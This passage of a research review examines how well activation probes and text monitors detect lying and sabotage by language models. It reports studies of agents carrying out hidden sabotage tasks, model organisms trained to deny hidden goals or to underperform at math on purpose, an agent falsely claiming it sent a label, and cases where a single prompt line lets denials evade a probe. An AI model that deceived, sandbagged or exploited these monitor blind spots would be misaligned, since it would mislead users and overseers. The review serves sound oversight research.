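R ranges from 1, when transfer is perfect and all the kinds together need no more samples than one does alone, to K, when transfer is at chance and each kind needs its own samples. The estimate was within a factor of two of the measured value for 12 of the 14 datasets with real samples and 8 of the 13 with generated ones. The individual measurements are uncertain, because the plausible values of m span more than a factor of ten for a third of the curves.

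Applying these results to deception is an inference. Deception seems most like instruction following, because whether a statement is a lie depends on what the speaker believes, just as whether a reply disobeys depends on the request. Replies that contradict a supplied document are close to contextual falsehoods, and the half-gain size for that dataset was 31 generated samples of the same kind, or 117 from the mixture. Checkervarty also cites 2024 work by Liu and colleagues on truthfulness, which is closer to deception. Their probes were as accurate with 10 samples from each dataset as with 800, but kept improving as they added datasets.

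Adding more training samples doesn't make up for using unrealistic ones. Checkervarty's probes approached an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00 with matching real samples, but leveled off between 0.84 and 0.96 with generated samples, and adding more generated samples didn't close the gap. A probe trained on staged lies could level off similarly when tested on natural ones.

### Still improving at 153,000 transcripts

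Hollinsworth and colleagues, by contrast, built a dataset of 163,016 transcripts from 28 families of scenarios, called FIBS (Falsehoods in Broad Settings). They could label so many because contextual falsehoods take little work to label. In one family, they start with an answer that MASK has already marked as truthful or deceptive, append a question such as "Did you answer accurately?", and write both "Yes" and "No" as replies. Each reply's label then follows automatically from the answer's label. Language models then filtered the transcripts, leaving an estimated 0.74% with wrong labels. The size of FIBS is therefore a poor guide to how much work human annotators would have to do.

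They trained four types of probe. The table gives their size for Qwen3.5-397B, a model with 397 billion parameters, and their AUROC on held-out FIBS transcripts. For the first two types, the AUROC is the average of six single-layer probes.

| Probe | How it works | Parameters | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinearEnsemble | Averages six linear probes, one per layer, at the last token | 24,582 | 0.925 |
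| MLPEnsemble | Replaces each linear probe with a small neural network | 6,294,534 | 0.956 |
| EFC | Joins six layers and uses the mean and covariance over tokens | 3,178,881 | 0.997 |
| Axial | A small transformer that combines information across tokens and layers | 7,347,969 | 0.998 |

The main test was detecting sabotage by AI agents in SHADE-Arena, where an agent carries out a task for a user and, in half of the runs, is also instructed to carry out a hidden task. After each step, Hollinsworth and colleagues appended the question "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They scored the step by how much the probe's output differed between the replies "No" and "Yes". "No" is a lie once the agent has started the hidden task. A language model marked where the hidden task began, and the researchers counted every step from that point on as positive.

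For three large agents, probe performance showed no clear sign of leveling off as the training data grew from 3,000 to 152,980 transcripts. Going from 39,000 transcripts to the full set improved AUROC in all 12 combinations of probe and agent, and nine of the gains were statistically clear. But eleven of the gains were small for almost four times as much data, between 0.0005 and 0.026. The other, for the MLPEnsemble probe on Kimi K3, was 0.175. Small gains can still matter when a probe is already good, because an improvement from 0.980 to 0.987 removes about a third of the remaining error.

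Part of the improvement may come from longer training rather than more labels. Each probe went through its training set once, in batches of 32, so the smallest set gave 94 updates and the largest almost 4,800. In a separate search for good settings, the LinearEnsemble and MLPEnsemble probes were usually still improving after one pass. Repeating the smaller sets until every probe had made the same number of updates would show how much the extra transcripts add.

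Hollinsworth and colleagues also varied the number of families while keeping the number of transcripts fixed. At 6,000 transcripts, using several families often worked better than using one, with clear AUROC gains of 0.016 to 0.049. At 39,000 transcripts, going from 14 families to 28 changed the average AUROC by at most 0.005.

A monitor may still need examples of many kinds of deception despite this result. Most FIBS families end with a question about the assistant's earlier answer, and the SHADE-Arena test ends with a question about the agent's conduct. These questions may turn many kinds of deception into a single kind, in which the model answers falsely about what it has just done. If so, the families would substitute for each other much as the high-stakes kinds do. The experiment also measures performance only on sabotage, so it would not show whether a family helps with other kinds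 of deception.

### Probes against text monitors

Hollinsworth and colleagues compared the probes with language models that rated each step's suspiciousness from 0 to 100 after reading the agent's messages and actions, but not its private reasoning. One comparison used BashArena, a set of programming and system administration tasks in which the hidden task might be to leak passwords or disable a firewall. The table shows recall at a 1% false positive rate for the EFC probe and Claude Haiku 5.5 on the same steps.

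| Agent | Haiku AUROC | EFC AUROC | Haiku recall | EFC recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.976 | 0.980 | 35% | 73% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0.967 | 0.972 | 51% | 66% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.967 | 0.991 | 48% | 92% |

The AUROCs are close, but the probe catches many more sabotage steps at a low false-positive rate. Some text monitors have low recall because their scores are coarse. GPT-6.1 Sol had AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.96 on BashArena, but so many honest steps received the maximum score that no threshold could keep false positives to 1%. Some of those steps received the maximum score because Sol's provider had blocked the request, and the researchers counted blocked requests as suspicious.

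The probes' lead also depends on the follow-up question used. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared three questions on the test transcripts and chose "Did you take actions towards a hidden side task?" for BashArena. For Qwen3.5-397B, this question gave every probe an AUROC 0.03 to 0.06 higher than the question they used on SHADE-Arena. With the SHADE-Arena question, the EFC probe's AUROC would have been below Haiku's. They also used the same honest steps to set each detector's threshold and measure its false-positive rate, so the rate could be higher in real use.

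On SHADE-Arena, the EFC probe caught 73% of sabotage steps by Qwen3.5-397B, while Qwen monitoring its own transcripts caught 30%. For Kimi K3, GPT-6.1 Sol caught about as many as the EFC probe (65.1% and 64.5%, respectively). The best probe for Nemotron-3 Ultra was LinearEnsemble, the smallest of the four, so larger probes don't always perform better. A large training set also didn't compensate for a weak model, as the best probe on Qwen3.5-2B caught only 14%.

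### More data about the wrong lies

Extra training data can make a probe slightly worse at detecting kinds of lies it wasn't trained on. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured what an outside auditor gains from more data, larger probes and more access to a model's internals. They used four open-weight models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The training lies came from Liars' Bench and were all of one type, in which the system prompt told the model to answer incorrectly when asked whether a simple statement was true.

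The auditor had between 100 and 3,000 transcripts. At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the user's question and the model's reply. Further levels added the probabilities the model had assigned to its own words, then activations, one layer at a time, starting near the output. The table gives AUROCs on new statements for the largest probes, averaged over the four models.

| What the probe reads | 100 transcripts | 1,000 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
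|---|---|---|---|
| Question and reply | 0.698 | 0.829 | 0.863 |
| Plus word probabilities | 0.727 | 0.871 | 0.904 |
| Plus one layer near the output | 0.924 | 0.974 | 0.981 |
| Plus four more layers | 0.942 | 0.987 | 0.993 |

On average, training on 100 transcripts with one layer of activations worked better than training on 3,000 transcripts without activations. Probe size mattered much less. With 3,000 transcripts, increasing the probe from about 1,200 parameters to 30,000 raised the score by at most 0.035, and logistic regression did about as well as the neural networks.

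The advantage of activations may be partly an artifact. The probe had no access to the system prompt, but the model had it in context when producing the activations, so they could reveal the instruction to lie. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may have learned to detect that instruction. The instruction is an imperfect clue, though, because replies that ignored it and gave the right answer counted as honest.

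They then tested the same probes on lies that weren't in the training data. In one dataset, HP-KR, models falsely denied having hazardous knowledge. In another, models chose a wrong option for a hazardous question, and in a third, they described themselves as the opposite of what they usually claim to be. With 3,000 transcripts and full access, the average AUROC was 0.99 on the familiar lies and 0.67 on the unfamiliar ones. For wrong options, it was 0.49 on Llama and 0.47 on Mistral, no better than chance.

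Going from 100 transcripts to 3,000 improved detection of familiar lies by about 0.05 when the probe could read activations. On unfamiliar lies, average AUROC with full access rose from 0.695 at 100 transcripts to 0.701 at 300, then fell to 0.668 at 3,000. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the extra data made the probes more specific to the training lies, though four of the eleven combinations of model and test set improved. The extra transcripts added little variety, because each model had only about 300 training statements and the larger samples reused them.

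The "Did you lie?" probe is a more extreme case of many examples with little variety. According to von Klinski and colleagues, its training set of 129,776 responses is the largest of any of the eight published probes they tested. Cooney and colleagues explain that all of those responses come from one scenario, in which the model says which country a famous city is in and then answers a question about whether it lied. This is the probe that scored only 0.328 on Llama after a character's prompt.

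Tens of examples may also be too few for some kinds of lie. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, the detectors had AUROCs of only 0.53 to 0.72 when separating spontaneous deception from truthful responses, compared with 0.90 or more for instructed deception. The test data for the smaller model alone contained 271 spontaneous cases. If the training data was at least as large and had a similar mix, the detector was trained on far more than 7 to 17 spontaneous examples and still learned little from them. Instructed lies may have dominated the training data, or spontaneous lies may be harder to learn.

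### Adding up the labels

Checkervarty's rule gives a rough estimate of how many samples a monitor needs to cover several kinds of deception. Suppose a developer wants to cover 16 kinds, and a probe trained on one kind has an AUROC of 0.67 on the others, the average that Goyal and colleagues found. The multiplier R is then 1 + 2 × 15 × 0.33, or about 11. If each kind needs 7 to 17 samples to reach half of the possible gain, the mixture needs about 75 to 185. Reaching 90% of the gain takes nine times as many if the curve has a steepness of 1, or roughly 700 to 1,700 samples, half of them honest.

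This estimate is far more than ten labels and far fewer than 153,000, but it depends on assumptions that nobody has tested for deception. There could be many more than 16 kinds of deception. A probe trained on one kind can also do worse than chance on another, as when a probe trained on plain lies gives low scores to false denials of knowledge. R can then exceed the number of kinds, because training on samples of one kind makes the probe worse at detecting another.

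The estimate also assumes that the developer can produce examples of every kind on purpose. If a kind makes up one response in 10,000 and nobody has thought to elicit it, the developer would have to label about 30,000 random responses for a 95% chance of finding at least one example.

Testing the monitor also takes labeled examples, possibly more than training it does. If a monitor catches nine of ten test lies of some kind, its true recall for that kind could plausibly be from 56% to nearly 100%. Measuring a recall of 90% to within 5 percentage points takes about 140 lies. Doing this for 16 kinds takes more than 2,200 labeled lies, which the developer can't also use for training.

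## Does the separation survive when the liar or the traffic changes?

A developer who has paid for labels will want the monitor to keep working after the model's next round of training, or when users start pasting in whole code repositories. The labeled responses then come from a different distribution than the new ones. Unlabeled responses from the new distribution are plentiful, and they may be enough to update the monitor if each cluster has drifted only a little. But if a new kind of lie has appeared close to the old honest responses, updating on unlabeled responses can make the monitor worse.

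### When old labels can spread to new data

*A Theory of Label Propagation for Subpopulation Shift* (Cai, Gao and colleagues, 2021) shows when labels can spread in this way. In a subpopulation shift, each class consists of several groups, and the new data contains different groups from the old. For example, the old photographs of dogs might show poodles eating dog food, while the new ones show Labradors eating meat. For a deception monitor, the old lies might be wrong answers to trivia questions, while the new ones are false progress reports from a coding agent.

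The theory pairs each old group with a new group that has the same label. Labels can spread between the two groups if small changes connect them and almost never turn a member of one class into a member of the other. A small change is one that should not change the label, such as cropping a photograph or rewording a sentence.

The expansion condition makes "link" precise. An old group and its new partner form a pair, each with half the total weight. Any part of the pair that holds at most half the weight can be enlarged by adding every point that small changes can reach from it. The pair satisfies the condition if, for some c above 1, every such enlarged part holds at least c times the weight of the original part or covers the whole pair. If an empty gap between the two groups were too wide for small changes to cross, the pair would fail the condition, because the old group holds exactly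 half the weight and enlarging it would add none.

The learner starts with a classifier trained on the old labels. Within every old group, this classifier must give the right label more often than any wrong one, by a margin of at least γ. The learner then considers only classifiers whose answers flip under small changes for at most a share μ of the data, and picks the one that agrees most often with the starting classifier on the old data. If the correct labels also respect the limit μ, and no group's share of the data grows by more than a factor of r, then

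error on new data ≤ max((c + 1)/(c − 1), 3) × 8rμ/γ.

The starting classifier can be wrong about everything in the new data. Suppose it correctly labels 90% of each old group, so γ is 0.8, and let c be 1.5 and r be 2. If small changes flip the correct label for one response in 10,000, the bound on the error is 1%. At one in 100, the bound is 100%, which guarantees nothing.

Each of these conditions is harder to meet for deception. Image researchers have a standard list of edits that don't change whether a picture shows a dog, but there is no such list for honesty, and inserting "not" can turn an honest sentence into a lie. If a kind of deception is absent from the old data, its old share is zero, so r is infinite. The bound also covers total error, and Cai and colleagues allow some small groups to end up with entirely wrong labels, which could include a rare kind of lie.

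The theory allows labels to spread between old and new groups that don't touch, as long as a third set of unlabeled data fills the space between them. For example, labels from short conversations could spread to very long ones through unlabeled conversations of every length in between. Nobody seems to have tried this with a deception monitor. On an image task with new subgroups, a method that enforced consistent answers under image edits raised accuracy on the new subgroups from 56.7% to 72.6%, still well below the 91.9% that ordinary training achieved on the old ones.

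### How self-training amplifies errors

Self-training uses unlabeled data more simply. The monitor labels the new responses itself, then retrains on those labels as if they were correct.

In a simple example, each response has a single score, with a standard deviation of 1 in every group. The old honest responses center on 0 and the old lies on 10. The monitor's boundary is halfway between the two averages, at 5. A new group of lies then appears, as large as each old group and centered on 4. The monitor catches the 16% of new lies that score above 5 and labels the rest honest.

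When the monitor retrains on all three groups, the mislabeled lies raise the honest average to 1.7, and the few new lies it caught lower the deceptive average to 9.4. The boundary moves to 5.5, and recall on the new lies drops to 6%. After a few more rounds, the boundary settles at about 5.9 and recall at 3%.

If the new lies had centered on 6 instead, the monitor would have caught 84% of them at first and 97% in the end. Self-training helps only if the monitor starts out mostly right, and otherwise makes it worse. In both cases the monitor agrees more and more with its own labels, so unlabeled data can't reveal the failure, but a few labeled lies from the new group would.

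*Complementary Benefits of Contrastive Learning and Self-Training Under Distribution Shift* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2023) proves a similar result for a model of data with two kinds of feature. One separates the classes in both old and new data, with a margin of γ. The other predicts the label perfectly in the old data but is noise in the new data, with a standard deviation of σ. Self-training reaches nearly perfect accuracy on the new data if γ is at least σ, but ends near chance if γ is less than half of σ and σ is at least 1.

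The cue from a prompt template is a feature of the second type, and a probe that relies mostly on it would probably start where self-training fails. Self-training can still be worth trying. Across eight image benchmarks, it raised Garg and colleagues' average accuracy on new data from 48.9% to 57.0%, and accuracy reached 67.6% when they first used the unlabeled data to learn better features. Self-training could help or hurt a deception monitor, depending on where the new lies fall, and only experiments can show which.

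### From prompted lies to trained ones

In most probe experiments, researchers tell a model to lie, but a monitor also has to catch lies that a model has learned to tell. Cooney and colleagues compared the two kinds of lie using four detectors. The first two are the instruction-pair probe and the "Did you lie?" probe. The third follows the model's answer with 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions and classifies the answer by how strongly the model leans toward "yes" on each. The fourth is GPT-5.5 Pro, a language model that reads the transcript and the chain of thought, which is the reasoning that many models write before they answer.

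On prompted lies, all four detectors tended to do better on more capable models. Across the 31 models, the rank correlation between balanced accuracy and an index of general capability ranged from 0.41 to 0.71. The trend has large exceptions. The "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.93 on GLM-4.7 but only 0.73 on the more capable Kimi K2.6.

To study trained lies, Cooney and colleagues built 13 model organisms, in seven designs, from two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters. One organism fabricates citations on AI safety questions, another deliberately underperforms on math questions in English, and two act on a belief about the user's gender while denying that they have one. For each organism, they described the behavior in a system prompt, collected the model's reasoning and answers under that prompt, and had another model tidy them up. They then fine-tuned the model on the results with the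 prompt removed.

Each detector had to distinguish an organism's lies about its hidden behavior from honest answers to similar questions, such as whether it knew the user's age. The researchers trained the probes separately for each organism, so the drop below doesn't come from reusing a probe trained on a different model. These are the medians for the three detectors that don't read the reasoning.

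| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-pair probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The instruction-pair probe still ranks a trained lie above an honest answer three times out of four (an AUROC of 0.75), even though its balanced accuracy is near chance. If scores for lies and honest answers follow bell curves of equal width, the best threshold would give a balanced accuracy of about 0.68. The researchers had set the threshold on everyday Alpaca requests, and it was therefore badly placed for these organisms. An operator could move it, but would need labeled lies from the organism to know where.

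Two of these detectors seem unable to recognize this style of lie, whether it comes from training or a prompt. Cooney and colleagues gave the ordinary Qwen 3.5 model the gender secret in a system prompt instead of fine-tuning it. The instruction-pair probe and the unrelated questions still failed, with balanced accuracies of 0.50 and 0.51. The "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 on the prompted secret, so its drop on the trained version probably comes from fine-tuning.

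The judge that reads the reasoning kept a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the organisms. This judge had an advantage because the researchers had removed training examples whose reasoning didn't clearly show the hidden belief. When an organism's reasoning includes "I do know the user is female" and its answer denies this, the lie is easy to catch. On Llama-3.3-70B, which writes no such reasoning, the same judge scored only 0.53 on prompted lies.

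### A larger probe on the same organisms

Hollinsworth and colleagues reached a more favorable conclusion about probes using the seven organisms built on Qwen 3.6. They trained their axial probe, the small transformer, on the FIBS transcripts, separately for each organism. They then asked each organism about its own hidden goal and about goals it didn't have. The organisms usually denied having any of these goals, which was a lie only when the question was about their own. They deleted the reasoning, appended "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probe's scores for "Yes" and "No".

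They added an eighth organism of their own. When the system prompt describes the user as an enterprise customer, the organism steers questions about computer chips toward a fictional cloud provider called Bird Labs, and denies doing so.

| Hidden behavior | AUROC | Recall at a 2% false-positive limit | AUROC after an example of the behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends Bird Labs | 0.997 | 94% | 1.000 |
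| Dodges requests that could harm animals | 0.935 | 50% | 0.977 |
| Praises work by Anthropic researchers | 0.913 | 42% | 0.987 |
| Fabricates citations | 0.913 | 37% | 0.988 |
| Promotes itself | 0.904 | 17% | 0.959 |
| Assumes the user is male | 0.830 | 25% | 0.876 |
| Assumes the user is female | 0.806 | 48% | 0.927 |
| Underperforms at math | 0.626 | 5% | 0.927 |

Five of the eight AUROCs are above 0.9, so the probe can often tell apart two denials that look alike, but its median recall is only 40%. The probe also does only about as well as asking the model whether it responded truthfully. Hollinsworth and colleagues measured how strongly each organism leaned toward "No" over "Yes" when asked this. The measure needs no probe or training data, and its median AUROC was 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe.

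The two studies disagree less than their summaries suggest, since one emphasizes balanced accuracy and the other AUROC. When Hollinsworth and colleagues compared both probes by AUROC, the "Did you lie?" probe had a median of 0.75 and the axial probe 0.94. Their own single-layer linear probes reached 0.74 to 0.86, depending on the layer. Using more layers and tokens therefore explains about half of the axial probe's lead if it is compared with the best single layer, and all of it if compared with the worst. The training data, the questions and the choice of base models also differ, and nobody has separated their effects.

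In that comparison, the axial probe's input included the chain of thought, which for these lies states the hidden goal. The probe averaged 0.95 on the two gender organisms, compared with about 0.82 in the main experiment, where its input left out the reasoning. The inputs also differed in other ways, but some of the probe's lead may come from having the hidden goal stated in its input.

Changing one line of the prompt made the probe miss nearly all of the Bird Labs organism's denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained the organism to behave like the original model when the system prompt describes the user as a free-tier customer. Under that prompt, it still denied having the goal, but the probe's AUROC dropped from 0.997 to 0.745 and its recall from 94% to 2%, even though the weights were the same. The researchers suggest that the free-tier persona may in some sense believe its denial.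 If so, the probe is right not to flag it, but an auditor who interviews the model as a free-tier customer will miss the goal. An honest denial and a lie would also be only one prompt line apart, and the theory of spreading labels requires links between honest and deceptive examples to be rare.

### Does the organism believe what it denies?

The same question about belief applies to the math organism. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that their probe may be right about this organism too, because it may not believe it has the goal when it denies having it. They note that its reasoning tends to use the words "I am trained to" underperform rather than "I do". They also tried an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Its AUROC on this organism was 0.80, its lowest on the eight, and it caught 6% of the lies at the 2% limit.

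Their main evidence is in the table's last column, where the previous turn contains an example of the hidden behavior, such as a math question and the organism's deliberately wrong answer. With the example, the AUROC for the math organism rose from 0.626 to 0.927. The example may have cued the organism's hidden goal. But it also added evidence to the transcript, because only the lies followed a visible example of the behavior. Lies that nobody could have recognized from the text therefore became partly contextual, and the probe had been trained on contextual falsehoods.

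Cooney and colleagues' belief test supports the opposite conclusion. They gave organisms new tasks where the trained belief matters, to check that it affects more than their answers about themselves. On 94% of new math questions, including a hedge-fund interview puzzle, the math organisms reasoned about underperforming. That was the best result of any organism tested this way. The gender organisms' tasks included translating sentences into French, where some word endings depend on the speaker's gender. They acted on the trained belief in 60% of cases on Qwen 3.5 and 78% on Qwen 3.6.

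Both studies could be right if the organism holds the belief while it does math but not while it answers questions about itself. But Hollinsworth and colleagues kept only lies whose reasoning mentioned the hidden goal. If that reasoning is good evidence of belief, the probe failed; if it isn't, the labels for every organism become less certain. For the gender organisms, at least, the probe seems to be the limiting factor. The activation oracle scored 0.98 and 0.99 on them, so the activations contained information that the probe missed.

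Smith and colleagues argued in 2025 that many organisms may produce false denials by reflex, without believing otherwise. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of earlier organisms and found limited evidence of belief in most of them. In one case, the developers wrote that their models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging". Many earlier organisms also build on Llama-3.3-70B, which is unreliable when asked about itself. Even with no hidden goal, it falsely confessed in response to 4 of 22 questions about hidden objectives and similar training. It also falsely confessed to four of the organisms' behaviors in 18% to 20% of answers, while two Qwen models did so in at most 2.5%.

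Some labels are doubtful even when the lie concerns a plain fact. Cooney and colleagues had another model check the answer key for Llama's responses to the hazardous multiple-choice questions in Liars' Bench, and it disagreed with the key in 34% of the cases labeled as lies and 13% of those labeled honest. Wrong labels may help explain why Goyal and colleagues' probes were at chance on such lies, but they are probably not the full explanation, because a perfect detector would still score about 0.77 even if every disputed label were wrong.

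Experimenters can explain away almost any detector failure by saying the model lacked the relevant belief, so they would need to establish that belief before looking at the detector's scores. They would also need to establish it in the conversation where the lie occurs, because the Bird Labs organism suggests that beliefs can depend on one line of the prompt.

### Lies from ordinary training

Organisms may also be unrealistic because of how they are trained. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that fine-tuning on a narrow topic leaves strong biases in a model's activations, and that simple tools can recover the topic from them. Such a trace can't separate an organism's lies from its honest answers if both contain it equally. But it could shift all the scores past a fixed threshold, or be strongest on questions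 about the trained behavior. A model that learned to deceive gradually, during broad training, might have no such trace.

Political censorship is an example of deceptive behavior that safety researchers did not deliberately train into models. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked six models developed in China 90 politically sensitive questions and had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate how deceptive the answers were. With the follow-up question, every probe had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on the five larger models and between 0.61 and 0.80 on the smallest, Qwen3.5-2B.

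The threshold also transferred well to the four larger Qwen models. When set to flag 5% of honest FIBS transcripts, the axial probe caught 86% to 100% of these models' deceptive answers and flagged at most 4% of their honest ones. On Qwen3.5-2B, it flagged most honest answers too.

This is the best evidence that a boundary learned from artificial falsehoods can hold for a trained behavior, but the test is easier than real monitoring. The researchers used only answers the judge rated clearly deceptive or clearly truthful, which excluded 81% to 92% of each model's answers. The truthful answers came from only 2 to 22 questions per model, so the subject of the question could have helped the probes distinguish them from the deceptive ones. The judge also rated whether an answer was false, which doesn't establish that the model believed otherwise.

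A test that did measure belief gave similar but weaker results. In it, a hint pushed the models to abandon an answer they had given consistently without it. At the threshold from FIBS, the axial probe caught 53% to 97% of lies from the larger models and flagged at most 7% of honest answers. On the two models with the fewest active parameters, it flagged 20% to 97% of honest answers, depending on the model and setting.

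### From short conversations to long ones

Traffic can change even if the model stays the same. Kramár and colleagues trained probes for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on short prompts, then tested them on prompts full of code that included requests for help with cyberattacks. Ordinary code-filled prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long ordinary prompts flagged |
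|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, averages all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention, learned weights for tokens | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Adds 20 maximum token scores | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Attention within sliding windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

The linear probe fails because averaging dilutes the signal. If 50 tokens of a request score 10 each and all the others score 0, the average is 1 in a prompt of 500 tokens and less than 0.001 in one of 900,000, so any threshold that suits the short prompt will miss the long one.

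Taking the highest token score avoids dilution, but a longer prompt has more chances to trigger a false alarm. Suppose each harmless token independently has a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the threshold. A 1,000-token prompt would then trigger a false alarm 0.1% of the time, and a 900,000-token prompt would do so 59% of the time. The probe in the table that sums 20 such maximums, each from a different learned score, flagged most of the long ordinary prompts.

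Kramár and colleagues selected a design that computes a weighted average within every window of ten tokens and uses the highest result. This reduces the influence of a single odd token while still letting a short harmful passage stand out. An attention probe that also trained on long prompts did about as well, but took 22 times the resources to train.

These results are encouraging for the cluster assumption because the boundary between harmful and harmless tokens may have barely moved. Most of the failure came from the rule for combining token scores, which the researchers fixed without labels from long prompts. The same fix could help monitors detect a false sentence in a long conversation. An omission is harder to detect because it may not appear in any ten-token window.

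Hollinsworth and colleagues avoid much of the problem because their probes use only the activations from the final exchange, which contains the follow-up question. Their more general questions still led to false positives on the BashArena episodes because those episodes are long.

### From borrowed text to the model's own

Many datasets contain off-policy text, which another model or a person wrote and the experimenter only feeds through the monitored model. In use, a monitor mostly sees on-policy text, which the model writes itself. When a model processes someone else's lie, its activations may lack whatever accompanies the decision to lie. A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog describes this mismatch as one possible reason earlier lie detectors failed, since they may have learned the wrong features.

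In *The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation*, Kirch, Dower and colleagues (2025) compared four sources of training data for probes of eight behaviors: responses where the model showed the behavior naturally, under an incentive, or on instruction, and off-policy text. Probes for behaviors that are evident in the text generalized well, but probes for behaviors that depend on intent, including deception, sycophancy and sandbagging, were fragile when the domain changed. To predict whether a probe will fail in real monitoring, they propose testing it on responses the model gives under an incentive.

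Off-policy data may be good enough for training probes when the evidence for a lie is in the text, and much less reliable when only the model's beliefs or intentions make a statement a lie. The FIBS results fit this distinction, which comes from Kirch and colleagues. Almost all of FIBS is off-policy. Only two of the models that Hollinsworth and colleagues studied had written any of the transcripts, and they contributed 3% and 0.7% of them. Probes trained on FIBS still detected sabotage by agents that wrote their own actions, but the evidence was in the text in both cases, because FIBS consists of contextual falsehoods and the follow-up question turns sabotage into one as well.

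All of these changes can happen without anyone aiming at the monitor, and optimization against a monitor can also move the boundary.

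## Is the gap wide enough when deception is rare?

When deception is rare, a monitor can raise more false alarms than anyone could investigate, even if its decision boundary stays in the right place and nobody tries to evade it. If one response in 10,000 is deceptive, a false-positive rate of 1% produces about 100 false alarms for every deceptive response, caught or missed. The monitor is then useful only if many deceptive responses score higher than almost all honest ones, and AUROC measures that poorly.

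### The tail of the honest scores

AUROC compares every deceptive response with every honest one, so the top 1% of honest scores can change it by at most 0.01. Suppose all the deceptive responses score below that top 1% and above the other 99%. The AUROC is then 0.99, but a threshold that flags 1% of honest responses catches no deception.

The probes in *AgentDecept* come close to this case. The researchers gave nine models everyday tasks in simulated apps, under pressures such as a faulty tool or a conflicting order from someone in authority. In one run, an agent couldn't forward an unreadable return label, so it created a text file with the original filename and told the user it had sent the printable label. A language model compared each agent's reports with the record of what had happened. The researchers fed the transcripts through an open-weight model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained linear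 probes on its activations to detect false claims, concealment and evasive wording. Each run's score was the highest score of any token in the agent's text.

The table gives results on runs by Gemini models. The last three columns show recall at thresholds that flag 1%, 2% and 5% of neutral turns.

| Target | Runs with / without it | AUROC | 1% | 2% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 37 / 295 | 0.979 | 18.9% | 56.8% | 100% |
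| Any of the three | 39 / 293 | 0.943 | 17.9% | 35.9% | 74.4% |

If the scores followed bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.979 would correspond to a recall of about 71% at 1% false positives. At that rate, the probe for false claims caught 7 of 37 deceptive runs (19%). With so few runs, its true recall could be from about 10% to 35%, still far below 71%. At 5% false positives, the probe did better than the bell curves predict. Most deceptive runs therefore seem to score in a narrow band, above nearly all honest turns but below the few highest-scoring honest turns.

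Detectors for other kinds of misbehavior have the same problem. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani et al., 2026) tested detectors of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). For one type of jailbreak, a detector's recall jumped from 11% to 100% when its false-positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) used a probe to predict whether an agent would obey malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output. The probe had an AUROC of 0.922, but at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed at least once in up to ten attempts.

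Choosing a probe by its AUROC can worsen its performance at low false-positive rates. In a separate test on predicting refusals, Gao retrained a probe to rank examples well only where the false-positive rate is below 10%. AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at a threshold set for 10% false positives, recall rose from 77.8% to 81.1% and actual false positives fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. The method is not reliable, though, because a version aimed at 5% lowered recall from 71.9% to 57.4%.

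### One deceptive response in 10,000

If 100 of a million responses are deceptive and the *AgentDecept* rates for false claims apply per response, the monitor catches about 19 of the 100 at the 1% threshold and raises about 10,000 false alarms. Its precision, the share of alarms that are correct, is about 0.2%. If a person takes two minutes to check each alarm, finding those 19 responses takes more than 330 hours. At the 2% threshold, the monitor catches about 57 deceptive responses and raises about 20,000 false alarms, for a precision of 0.3%.

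The study counts catches per run but false alarms per neutral turn, and runs average 16 turns. As with Gemini's long prompts, each extra turn is another chance for a false alarm. Gao calculates that a rate of 5% per step becomes 40% over ten independent steps. By the same arithmetic, a rate of 1% per turn becomes 15% over 16 turns, though the rate per run could be much lower if the false alarms cluster in a few runs.

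The AUROC suggests that false alarms cluster in a small share of honest runs, provided that it compares whole runs. At the 1% threshold, 81.1% of deceptive runs score too low to trigger an alarm, so every honest run that triggers one scores higher than all of them. An AUROC of 0.979 means that at most 2.1% of pairs of one honest and one deceptive run are in the wrong order. The share of honest runs with a false alarm is therefore at most 0.021/0.811, or 2.6%. In a million runs, up to 26,000 honest runs would trigger false alarms, while the monitor would catch the same 19 deceptive runs.

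Precision depends heavily on how common deception is, and nobody knows how common it is in ordinary use. In the *AgentDecept* runs that put models under pressure, the judge found deception in none of Claude Opus 5's 472 classified runs and in 114 of Gemini 3.1 Pro's 459. If a quarter of responses were deceptive, the same probe at the same 1% threshold would have a precision of 86%.

Suppose one response in 10,000 is deceptive, and an operator wants to catch half of the deceptive responses and have half the alarms be correct. The monitor can then flag only one honest response in 20,000. If its scores for honest and deceptive responses follow bell curves of equal width, the centers must be 3.9 standard deviations apart, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.997. When the two groups are equally large, a gap of just over two standard deviations produces two visible humps, so deception could form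 a distinct cluster and still be too close to the honest responses for a usable alarm.

### Where to put the threshold

Setting a threshold requires only honest examples. For a false-positive rate of 1%, the operator scores a sample of honest examples and puts the threshold at the 99th percentile of their scores. If the sample is small, the true false-positive rate may be well above 1%.

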